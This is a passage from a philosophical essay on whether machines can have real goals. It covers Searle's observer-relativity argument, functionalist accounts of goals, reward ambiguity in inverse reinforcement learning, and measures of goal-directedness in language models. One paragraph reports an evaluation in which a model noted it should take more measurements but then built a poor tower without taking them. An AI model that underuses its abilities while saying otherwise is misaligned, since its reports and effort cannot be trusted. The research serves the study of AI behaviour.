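Bedau's own explanation is that the marble is not goal-directed because its behaviour is not good for anyone. Regulating the blood is good for the mammal, and the governor is good for the people who use the engine. If an animal had an organ of balance that worked by a marble in a bowl, the marble would roll as before, but it would be part of a goal-directed system. Bedau does not think that such benefits depend on what third parties value. Water is good for a plant because the plant can do well or badly, whereas a whirlpool in a draining bath needs water but has no interests that water could serve. His account is not a functional one, because it allows the same causal process to be goal-directed in one setting and not in another.

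Flint accepts the marble instead. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), he defines an "optimizing system" by a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, and a much smaller set, the target. The system must meet this condition:

from every configuration in the basin, the system tends to move into the target set, and it still does so after disturbances.

One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of two. It stores an estimate x and repeatedly moves it a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)², which is lowest when x² is 2:

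new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

If x starts at 1, the first step gives 1.004, and the estimate then rises slowly to 1.41421. If somebody overwrites it with 1.9 while the program is running, the next step gives about 1.888, and the estimate falls slowly to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference. Flint allows any starting number, but from −1 the estimate goes to −1.41421, and from 0, where the slope is zero, it never moves.

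Flint insists that the configurations in this example are of the computer's atoms, not of numbers. The program's target is therefore a pattern of voltages in some memory cells, and relabelling the voltages would make no difference, just as relabelling made none to the heating controller.

Flint's definition excludes a satellite, because it stays in its new orbit after we nudge it, and a bottle cap, because it keeps water molecules in the bottle but does not bring back one that has escaped. He counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system. Adding a robot that moves the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. He reserves "goal-directed agent" for a narrower class, which includes the robot but not a tree, even though a tree that loses a branch keeps growing towards its full size. He also describes a property he calls retargetability.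 We could make the robot take the ball to the top of the valley by altering a few memory cells, but no change that small would make the ball roll there by itself.

Neither Nagel's definition nor Flint's relies on anything that exists only by interpretation, but both leave choices to the investigator. We must choose which variables describe the system, how small the target has to be, and where the system ends. The tendency towards 18 to 20 °C belongs to the controller, the boiler and the room together, and it takes a further step to say that the controller has the goal. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes Nagel, writing in 1961, as leaving open whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis, since people before Newton had thought that falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed. On Flint's definition,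 at least, we can test a claim about a target by disturbing the system and watching where it goes.

### Causal role

Causal-role functionalists place the goal inside the system. They usually define it along these lines:

a system has the goal G if it is in a state that, together with its beliefs, produces behaviour that would tend to bring about G if those beliefs were true.

The last clause covers cases where the thing sought isn't there. A woman who wants milk walks to the fridge because she believes there is some in it. If there is none, walking to the fridge doesn't tend to get her milk, but it would if her belief were true.

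Experiments on animals show how one might look for such a state. Okasha describes two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for telling goal-directed actions from habits. The first is tested by teaching a rat to press a lever for a reward, then using conditioning to make the reward less attractive. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. If it stops, its pressing depended on whether it currently wanted the reward. The second criterion is that the animal must be sensitive to the causal connection between action and reward, so that it can learn when a different action starts to produce the reward. Dickinson argued that rats meet both criteria. Okasha thinks the second demands too much, because an animal could act on belief-like and desire-like states without being able to learn what causes what.

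An animal can be plastic and persistent without meeting the causal-role definition. When *Portia* spiders hunt, they take detours around obstacles, even when this means losing sight of the prey, and they seem to study the terrain before they set off. According to Okasha, experiments have shown that the spiders choose their direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision, and do not plan. The rule happens to lead them to the prey. Nothing in the spider appears to play the role of a belief about the route.

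In a well-known counterexample, the moral philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that one is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good in having radios on. His state combines with his beliefs as the definition requires, yet it hardly seems to be a desire, and it gives him no reason to act. A functionalist can reply that the man does have a goal, although a pointless one. But then a person or machine can have a goal even if reaching it doesn't matter to them, and Bishop and Nasuto find this kind of mattering missing in robots.

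The causes and effects in the definition do not depend on interpretation, but the beliefs may. A belief is about something, and if a machine's internal state could be about a room or a chessboard only because someone interpreted it that way, the belief would depend on an observer. Functionalists usually answer that a state is about the room because of its causal connections with the room, or because it was useful in the past for indicating the room's condition. Okasha adds that cognitive scientists routinely attribute unconscious representations to organisms and their parts. The causal-role account therefore needs a theory of content that does not mention interpreters, whereas the feedback account does not need one as long as its goals exist.

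### Selected function

The philosophers Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske looked to history. Wright's definition of goal-directed behaviour is roughly this:

behaviour B is for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Some bacteria swim towards water with more oxygen. Their ancestors that swam this way left more descendants than others did, so these bacteria swim this way today because it leads to oxygen. On Millikan's account, a thing's function is what its ancestors did that explains why copies of them exist. Dretske's account of learning relies on the history of a single animal instead. Garson's *A Critical Overview of Biological Functions* (2016) covers both cases by defining a trait's function as the activity that led it to reproduce, or simply persist, better than its rivals in a population.

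Having a function is not quite the same as having a goal. Okasha remarks that we can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what goal they have, because antlers are not a process or an activity. Even when a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. Wright described freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that they keep the light around them roughly constant, but he took the function of the movement to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha corrects the biology, since the movement more likely helps the plankton avoid predators, but he accepts that a goal and a function can differ in this way.

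The standard objection to the selection account concerns things without a history of selection. *Rethinking Biological Functions* gives the example of a bacterium with a new mutation that lets it digest a new kind of sugar. The trait helps it to survive straight away, but has no function on this account until selection has favoured it. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a more extreme case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy would walk to his house and seem to recognise his friends, but on the selection account it would have no goals. Millikan accepted this consequence. People who find that conclusion absurd can define functions by what a thing does now. *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function* (van Hateren, 2017) describes theories of this kind, which analyse how a mechanism serves the present capacities of the system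 that contains it.

Selection in nature does not depend on interpretation. Bacteria that swam towards oxygen would have left more descendants than others even if there had never been any conscious agents, so this fact is observer-independent by Searle's rough test. Searle nevertheless holds that people assign all functions, even those of hearts. People's intentions are among the causes in an artefact's history. A manufacturer fits a relay because it keeps rooms warm, and this remains a fact about the relay's past even if everybody later forgets it.

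### Seven test cases

The table applies the four accounts to seven things. One is a chess program that keeps a record of the board, works out which positions its possible moves would lead to, scores each by how close it is to winning, and chooses the move with the best result. Another is an imaginary lookup table that lists the move the program would make in every possible position. It would play exactly the same games as the program, but nobody could build it because there are far too many positions.

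| | Feedback | Persistence and plasticity | Causal role | Selected function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | No, because it is passive | Yes, unless we add a condition | No | No |
| River | No, because it is passive | Yes: the water reaches the sea around most obstacles | No | No, though Wright's formula may cover its channel |
| Heating controller | Yes | Yes, within the boiler's power | No: it has no separate belief and desire | Yes, through its designers |
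| Homing missile | Yes | Yes, until the fuel runs out | Doubtful | Yes, through its designers |
| Bacterium swimming towards oxygen | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, through natural selection |
| Chess program | Yes, if its distance from winning counts as an error | Yes: it can win in many ways | Yes, if its record of the board counts as a belief | Yes, through its designers or its training |
| Chess lookup table | The same as the program | The same as the program, while its entries are intact | No | Depends on how the entries got there |

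The marble fails the feedback test only because Rosenblueth and colleagues restrict purpose to active behaviour. Gravity pushes the marble back harder the further it is from the centre, at least near the bottom of the bowl, which is the same kind of relation as in the torpedo's steering rule. The restriction gives the right result for the marble and the river, but it might not for one of Bedau's pendulums, which swings above an electromagnet with its own battery. If the battery counts as part of the system, the system supplies some of the energy that brings the weight back.

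The entry for the river's channel shows a weakness in Wright's formula. Flowing water deepens the channel, and a deeper channel carries more water, so the channel is there partly because it carries water. Millikan's copying requirement excludes the channel because it isn't a copy of earlier channels. Garson's version might include it if the rivulets on a hillside count as a population in which those that carry the most water persist.

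We can test the chess program much as Dickinson tested rats. If an engineer reverses the scoring, so that losing positions get the highest scores, the program will play to lose, using the same record of the board. If the engineer falsifies the record instead, the program will choose moves that suit the recorded position. The scoring therefore works like a desire and the record like a belief, because we can change either without changing the other and they jointly determine the move. The lookup table has no such parts, so to make it play to lose, we would have to rewrite a vast number of entries one at a time. How the machines respond to these physical changes does not depend on how we label them.

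### Why the accounts disagree

Some of the disagreements arise because the accounts rely on different evidence. To apply the feedback or persistence account, we watch how something responds when we disturb it. The program and the lookup table respond to every position with the same move, so an account based only on outward behaviour can't separate them. The causal-role account can, because it also depends on what happens when we change something inside. The selection account may separate two things that are alike inside and out. If an exact copy of the heating controller formed by accident, it would keep a room at 18 to 20 °C just as well, but no part of it would be there because of what it does.

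The accounts can also agree that something has a goal but disagree about what the goal is. Suppose a heat-seeking missile turns away from an aircraft and hits a burning flare. It has succeeded if its goal is whatever condition brings its steering error to zero, but failed if its goal is the effect for which engineers chose its sensor, which was to hit aircraft. Similarly, the battery experiment showed that the heating controller responds to the voltage on its input wire, so by the feedback account its goal might be to keep that voltage in a certain range, with the warmth of the room as a side effect. Okasha concludes that behaviour alone leaves the goal "heavily underdetermined" and recommends looking at internal states instead.

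An account of goals should let us say that a broken controller is not doing what it should. Bedau points out that defining goals by persistence and plasticity gives the wrong answer. If a fault makes the controller hold the room at 30 °C, the controller is plastic and persistent with respect to 30 °C, so 30 °C counts as its goal. On the selection account, the controller is still for keeping the room at 18 to 20 °C and is doing it badly. The causal-role account can explain some failures as the result of false beliefs, but it cannot explain a fault in the desire itself.

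### Which premise functionalists deny, and at what price

A functionalist can accept that real goals are observer-independent, and that whatever consists in something observer-relative is itself observer-relative. But if "computing" means carrying out a function on labelled symbols, a functionalist denies premise 2, that a computer has its goals only by virtue of computing. All four accounts define a goal by how physical states respond, how they combine to produce behaviour, or why they are there, without mentioning 0s and 1s.

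If "computing" instead means the pattern of dependence among a machine's states, a causal-role functionalist might say that the chess program's goal consists in its computing, because the scoring and the record of the board are parts of that pattern. This functionalist accepts premise 2 but denies premise 1, that computation is observer-relative. Machine functionalists who allow free mappings must accept both premises, and therefore Searle's conclusion.

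The consequences of denying premise 2 depend on which account replaces it. If persistence and plasticity are enough for having a goal, marbles and rivers have goals. Nagel thought this would make the concept superfluous, because if nearly every process has a goal, we learn nothing about a machine by being told that it has one. Flint can reply that we learn something from how goal-directed a machine is. A ball in a valley stops at the first barrier, while a good robot would get the ball past many different ones. But this reply implies that the ball differs from the robot only in degree, and many people believe the ball has no goal at all.

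The feedback account excludes the ball but still counts a simple thermostat, with a sensor and a relay, as having a goal. Searle thought it obvious that such a thing has no beliefs or desires, and most people would agree. Defenders of the account can agree too, since they claim only that the thermostat steers towards a temperature, not that it believes anything or would mind failing. But they then have to admit that a machine could have a goal in their sense while lacking nearly everything else we associate with wanting something.

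The selection account avoids attributing goals to marbles, but it implies that an engineer who knew every physical detail of a machine might still not know whether it had a goal. The causal-role account has the strictest requirements for a goal, so it comes closest to what we mean when we say that a person wants something. However, it needs a theory of what gives beliefs their content.

A functionalist could also combine accounts, for example by requiring both a persistent tendency towards an outcome and separate internal states that work like a belief and a desire. The marble, the river, the heating controller and the lookup table would fail this test, and the chess program would pass if its record of the board really is about the board. The bacterium would probably fail, even though biologists such as Mayr regarded its search for oxygen as a clear case of a goal in nature.

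## Whether goals too are only attributed by observers

Functionalists can accept Searle's claim that 0s and 1s depend on an observer and still hold that some machines have goals. Searle can answer that if a thing has a goal only because we choose to describe it that way, goals are observer-relative too, and defining them without symbols doesn't help the functionalists.

### Searle on hearts and rivers

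In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle treats the heart's pumping of blood as a fact of cause and effect that would hold whatever anyone thought. He says that calling this the heart's function adds a standard, because it implies that a heart that stops pumping has malfunctioned. In his view, nature contains causes but no such standards, and we supply this one because we value life and survival. He writes that if people thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one.

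Searle treats as-if goals similarly. We say that a lawn is thirsty, or that water running downhill wants to reach the sea, but nobody means this literally. He argues that anyone who drops the distinction between such talk and a person's real thirst will find minds everywhere, because everything follows the laws of nature, and we can describe whatever a thing regularly does as what it is trying to do. Functionalists who ascribe a goal to a thermostat must therefore either ascribe one to the water too or identify a difference that does not depend on how we talk.

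Selected-function theorists answer that evolutionary history sets the standard for what an organ is supposed to do. Our ancestors' hearts made a thumping sound as well as pumping blood, but the sound didn't help keep anyone alive. A heart that stops pumping has therefore malfunctioned, whatever we value. The same reasoning applies even to things we want to fail. The malaria parasite has proteins for getting into red blood cells, and the researchers who try to block those proteins agree that this is their function.

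Searle objected that, under such theories, the function of a cold would be to spread cold germs, since colds wouldn't exist if they didn't spread. A biologist might accept a similar claim, that making people sneeze is a function of the virus, though not of anything in the patient. Searle is right that history doesn't establish what anyone ought to do. The history of hearts, for example, gives a surgeon no reason to repair one. But functionalists only need a standard of success and failure, which can exist without anyone having a reason to care about it.

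We cannot use history to identify the goals of a system that has no history, or to determine what a system is pursuing at the moment. Functionalists who infer a system's current goals from its behaviour face a version of Searle's objection supported by a proof.

### One behaviour, several rewards

Computer scientists sometimes use inverse reinforcement learning to teach a machine what people want. They record what someone does and look for a reward function that explains it, meaning a rule that scores each action in each situation, higher for better. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a reward of zero for everything always fits, because every action is then as good as any other. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that the problem is much worse when the agent may be irrational.

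They explain behaviour by two things, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy π, which gives the action for every situation:

p(R) = π

A perfectly rational planner picks the actions that earn the most reward, and other planners make mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both the reward R and the planner p from it.

In a small example, the heating controller faces two situations, a cold room and a hot one, and has two possible actions, running the boiler and leaving it off. Its policy is to run the boiler when the room is cold and leave it off when it is hot. The numbers below are invented.

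| Situation and action | R | −R | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, boiler on | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Cold, boiler off | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Hot, boiler on | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hot, boiler off | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

A planner that always picks the higher number in the R column turns the boiler on in the cold, because 0.7 is more than 0.1, and leaves it off in the heat, because 0.3 is more than −0.5. An anti-planner that always picks the lower number in the −R column does the same, because −0.7 is less than −0.1 and −0.3 is less than 0.5. The third column fits a planner that ignores rewards and simply follows the policy. So the controller might be a competent heater, a device that has the goal of freezing the room but always picks the worst action for that goal, or something with no preferences.

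Putnam's rock matched a program only for the run that actually happened, but here the reward and planner match the policy in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further watching adds nothing. The closer parallel is the gate that computes AND or OR depending on which voltage counts as 1. Switching that convention relabels both the inputs and the output, just as the reward and the planner both change sign here, so that the two changes cancel out.

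Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy. Adding a few lines to a program for the policy gives the planner that ignores rewards, so that pair is about as short as any pair can be. Reversing both signs also takes only a few more lines. The explanation we would give of a real person, by contrast, is probably long, because it has to describe that person's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result holds only for what they call reasonable programming languages, since one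 could design a language in which the right pair was the shortest.

They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong, and that observation cannot supply these assumptions. This conclusion is about what we can learn from behaviour. They refer throughout to a true decomposition that the observer fails to find, so they don't deny that one exists.

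Some of that missing evidence is inside the machine. A planner that ignores rewards would behave the same if we changed them. The chess lookup table would too, but the chess program plays to lose when an engineer reverses its scoring. The anti-planner is harder to rule out, because a circuit that selects the highest score also selects the lowest if we relabel each score as its negative. But by the causal-role definition, a state that reliably leads to a warm room can't be a desire for a cold one. This definition is also a normative assumption, but it settles what "desire" means without changing anything in the boiler.

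The definition is less decisive for people. A smoker who wants to stop may still light twenty cigarettes a day, so the definition has to allow for desires that usually fail, but it doesn't specify how often they can fail.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett accepted that ascribing a goal involves interpretation, but denied that this makes goals a fiction. He described three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we calculate what it will do from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it works as its makers or evolution designed it to, as we do when we set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett held that anything we can predict reliably and in detail from the intentional stance has beliefs and desires in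 the full sense.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the intentional stance as a pragmatic strategy with no metaphysical implications. Dennett claimed more for it in *Real Patterns* (1991), where he argued that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. The digits 010101, continued to a million places, contain a real pattern whether or not anyone notices it, because "half a million repetitions of 01" describes them completely.

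Dennett imagines a woman who answers the phone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. An eavesdropper can predict that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one with a bottle. A Martian who knew the position of every particle might predict the same thing after an immense calculation. But the Martian would not see that the car would still have arrived if one road had been closed or the first shop had sold out of wine, even though the particles would have moved quite differently.

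The river has no such pattern. If the water of the Jordan wanted to reach the ocean, we would expect it to find a way there, but it runs into the Dead Sea, more than 400 metres below sea level, and evaporates. We can predict this by assuming that water flows downhill, but not by assuming that it wants to reach the ocean. Dennett can therefore distinguish rivers from people without mentioning consciousness, although the distinction is one of degree. He also accepted that two interpretations might predict a creature's behaviour equally well, and thought that no deeper fact would then decide between them.

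### Three ways to measure it

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. They describe a moving object in a grid either as a device, which follows a table that gives its next move from its last move and what is in front of it, or as an agent, which takes the best route to one of four coloured balloons and sometimes makes a mistake. Each description gives some probability to the moves the object actually made. If the two start with equal odds, then by Bayes' rule

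P(agent, given the moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of those moves averaged over all the possible agents, and M_d is the same for all the possible devices. If M_g were 0.004 and M_d were 0.001, for example, the probability that the object is an agent would be 0.8.

A falling stone counts as a device because wanting to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it falls in a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, contains a network that picks strong moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short.

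Orseau and colleagues say that whether something is an agent is "observer-relative", because the answer depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each stance. Searle uses the term in a different sense. Two doctors with different information may give different probabilities that a child has measles, but their estimates don't affect whether the child has it. The comparison is inexact, because "agent" and "device" can both be true of one object. But how well each description predicts the object's moves doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to it.

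In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. They see a weakness in any test that considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, which makes it the best possible thing for stopping the water. Under their definition, the rock is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

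Their example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It ends up on the side it chose three times in four and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The chance of getting the cheese is

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

so a mouse that wants cheese should go right. If the experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, the two numbers change places, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left. If it keeps going right, it was not going there for the cheese.

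Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat fails this strict test of agency, because it would still switch the device on in the cold if we replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the process that trains a machine as an agent, but usually not the finished machine if it no longer learns. The verdict depends on whether we ask about the thermostat alone or together with its designers, but each question has an answer.

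The third measure returns to prediction. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions if we assume that it is pursuing a given goal than if we guess at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility function U, which says how good each outcome is,

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

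D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. Each π′ is a model of an agent that pursues U with a given level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. E_π is the average over what the system does. The formula takes the score of the most accurate of these models and subtracts the score of a random guess.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 80 per cent, and its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50 in natural logarithms. A blind guess between the two options scores log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

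A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention this in a footnote and suggest adding a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. This convention would remove what is again the ambiguity between the planner and the anti-planner. They also warn that MEG depends on which variables we look at. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score, because it perfectly achieves the goal of acting as it does. So they take MEG to measure the evidence a set of variables provides for a goal, and say a low score doesn't show that a goal is absent.

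### Rajcic and Søgaard's case against measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching behaviour or by examining a machine's internal states.

They argue against behavioural tests with variations on the mouse example. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that is looking for cheese does no better than one that wanders about. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every route is again equally good. MEG is zero in the first case, and whether it is zero in the second depends on how we model the choice. Zero is reasonable as a measure of the evidence for a goal, but the first case shows that a mouse that really is searching can score zero, like the salmon whose stream has dried up.

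Their main objection is about how precisely we describe the goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger? Would it still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow? They think such questions have no general answer without an exact definition of the goal, and exact definitions don't carry over from toy examples to the world. But we can test several of these questions by swapping the cheese for another piece, or feeding the mouse first, and seeing whether it still runs. The results don't depend on us, although we have to decide which of them to sum up as "wanting cheese".

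They add that if two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other expects it to do. Exact calculations quickly become impossible in practice as the number of possible decisions grows. This limits what we can compute, but they caution that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against mechanistic tests on the grounds that different machines, or even different parts of one machine, can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so there may be no common sign to look for. They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the machine. A mouse that has learnt to look for something yellow may be after cheese without having any internal state that represents cheese. To support the first point, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two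 sorting tasks, and then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learnt. It did no better than chance. They acknowledge that the fault might lie with the classifier. Sorting points into two groups is also at best a marginal case of having a goal. The engineer who tests the chess program instead changes its scoring and watches what it does, a method that doesn't require all chess programs to be alike inside.

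They conclude that a measurement captures only how well a system fits the model we use to describe it. They don't think such measurements are worthless, and they recommend watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations. But somebody also has to decide what to vary and record in a simulation. If such choices were enough to make a result subjective, the results of the simulations they recommend would be subjective too.

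### Two tests of language models

Language models are harder to interpret than animals. We know roughly what drives a dog, so when it goes to the kitchen counter we can infer that it believes there is food there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so we know too little to make the same kind of inference. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove limits on how well we can predict an agent's actions in new surroundings from its behaviour alone, even if we assume that a model of the world guides the agent.

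Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of three, four or five blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. From its errors there, the researchers simulated 10,000 towers to find out how well it would build if it measured as carefully as it could. Their score is

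GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

If random towers averaged 15 cm and the model achieved 16.5 cm when full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, its GD would be 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not eliminate the shortfall. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks,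 which suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not just one test. The models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the method.

The score has the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early might be trying half-heartedly to build the tower, or trying both to build it and to keep its answer short, and its GD score is the same in both cases.

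Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B text maps of mazes between 7 and 15 squares wide and asked it to reach a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the useless key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer who saw only those moves might conclude that its goal was to collect keys.

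They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The better type got about 70 per cent of the squares right and placed the walker and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since there are only four moves, but the result suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Causal-role functionalists would distinguish a false belief from a missing desire in the same way.

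They would also want to see that changing the map changes the moves, and the evidence for this is weaker. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a maze in which the walker or the goal was elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when the replacement was made in all layers at once and at certain positions in the text. Changing a single layer where the probes had read the map had no effect. The experiments therefore show that the model contains the information, but not yet that it uses the decoded part to choose its moves.

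### Choosing a question and making a fact

All these measures depend on someone choosing which outcomes to consider, how finely to describe them and where the system ends. The measured length of a coastline similarly depends on the choice of ruler. A one-kilometre ruler gives a shorter length than a one-metre ruler because it skips the small inlets. Neither length is the real one, but once we have chosen a ruler, the shape of the coast determines the result.

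Money depends on us differently, because it exists only as long as people regard it as money. But if everyone stopped regarding the mouse as seeking cheese, it would still turn left when the cheese moved left. MEG would have the same value for bacteria that swim towards oxygen even in a world without conscious agents, although nobody would calculate it. The observer-dependence that Rajcic and Søgaard find in goals is therefore mostly the kind the coastline has.

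Two accounts of a system's goals and mistakes may sometimes fit everything inside and outside the system equally well. There may then be no fact about which account is right, just as there is no fact about exactly where a mountain ends and the valley begins. Anyone who insists on an exact boundary there is making it up. But people don't usually conclude from this that mountains are observer-relative, and Searle uses mountains as his example of something that isn't.

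Searle could accept that a machine has a real, measurable tendency to reach some outcome and still deny that this amounts to wanting anything. No measurement of the tendency could show that he is wrong. Dennett would reply that wanting requires nothing beyond the pattern of behavior. They would then disagree about what wanting is, rather than whether it exists only because an observer attributes it.

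### The same doubt about people and animals

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is about human beings, whose preferences they want machines to learn. Behaviour alone doesn't rule out that a woman who eats when she is hungry wants to starve but pursues that goal incompetently. We never take this possibility seriously, and people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

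The same doubt applies to animals. Rajcic and Søgaard cite the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, who argued that an animal's approach to food does not by itself show that it acts intentionally, and that only strict laboratory tests could. They also describe recordings from mice in which brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task, whatever the goal was. If having a goal required an internal picture of it, some of what mice do would not count as pursuing a goal.

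So if the need for interpretation shows that machines have no real goals, it shows the same of people and mice. Searle would not accept that, because he holds that a person's own desires are observer-independent. He could say that the woman knows she wants to eat, and that her conscious desire is real whatever an observer can work out. But people also have desires they are not conscious of. A man in dreamless sleep still wants to finish his novel, and a patient may learn from a therapist that he has been seeking recognition for years. Searle counts an unconscious state as a real desire only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. By that test the sleeper has a real desire and the heating controller does not, but the test depends on consciousness and makes no use of the claim that observers assign functions.

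## Whether a machine's goals are its own or its makers'

Even if a machine tends towards an outcome regardless of what anyone thinks, a critic can say that its goal comes from people. The heating controller steers towards 18 to 20 °C because its owners like to be warm. When it succeeds, they are comfortable and the controller gains nothing. Critics conclude that the controller's goal is derived from its owners' goals, rather than original to the controller.

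But something that comes from other people need not keep depending on them the way a banknote's value does. A woman may have a Glasgow accent because her parents had one, but the accent is hers, and she would keep it if they lost theirs.

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a vending machine whose coin tester accepts both American quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas. The tester depends on people in two ways. Its engineers made it accept coins of a certain size and weight, but what counts as a mistake depends on what its present owner uses it for. If a drinks company in Panama selects the tester to detect quarter-balboas, accepting an American quarter becomes an error, although nothing inside the tester has changed. A critic who calls a machine's goals borrowed has to show that they depend on how people use the machine, as this error does, and not just on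 how people built it, as the tester's mechanism does.

### Goals that designers and users supply

Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that people supply the goals of AI systems. Her example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It learns which of the user's messages are warning signs, and when it is unsure, it overestimates the risk and advises the user to seek help. The programmers did not list every sign in advance, so the program is autonomous in that it finds its own way to a goal. But the designers chose the goal of getting help to people in distress, and they chose to have the program overestimate the risk when it is unsure. If a system sets goals for itself, Popa counts these as sub-goals that serve its designers' goals.

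She still allows such systems a minimal kind of agency, because they are distinct from their surroundings and act by themselves according to a goal or norm. But she thinks only more advanced agents, such as adult humans, pursue goals of their own. Animals fall in between, with goals such as survival and reproduction that come from their biology.

Popa's main concern is responsibility. If a toy robot learns to run around a flat and injures a child, she holds its designers responsible even though no programmer taught it to do that, because they should have considered the child's safety as well as the child's entertainment. This is convincing, but it does not require the robot's goals to be the designers' goals. A dog's owner can be responsible when the dog bites the postman, even though she never wanted it to.

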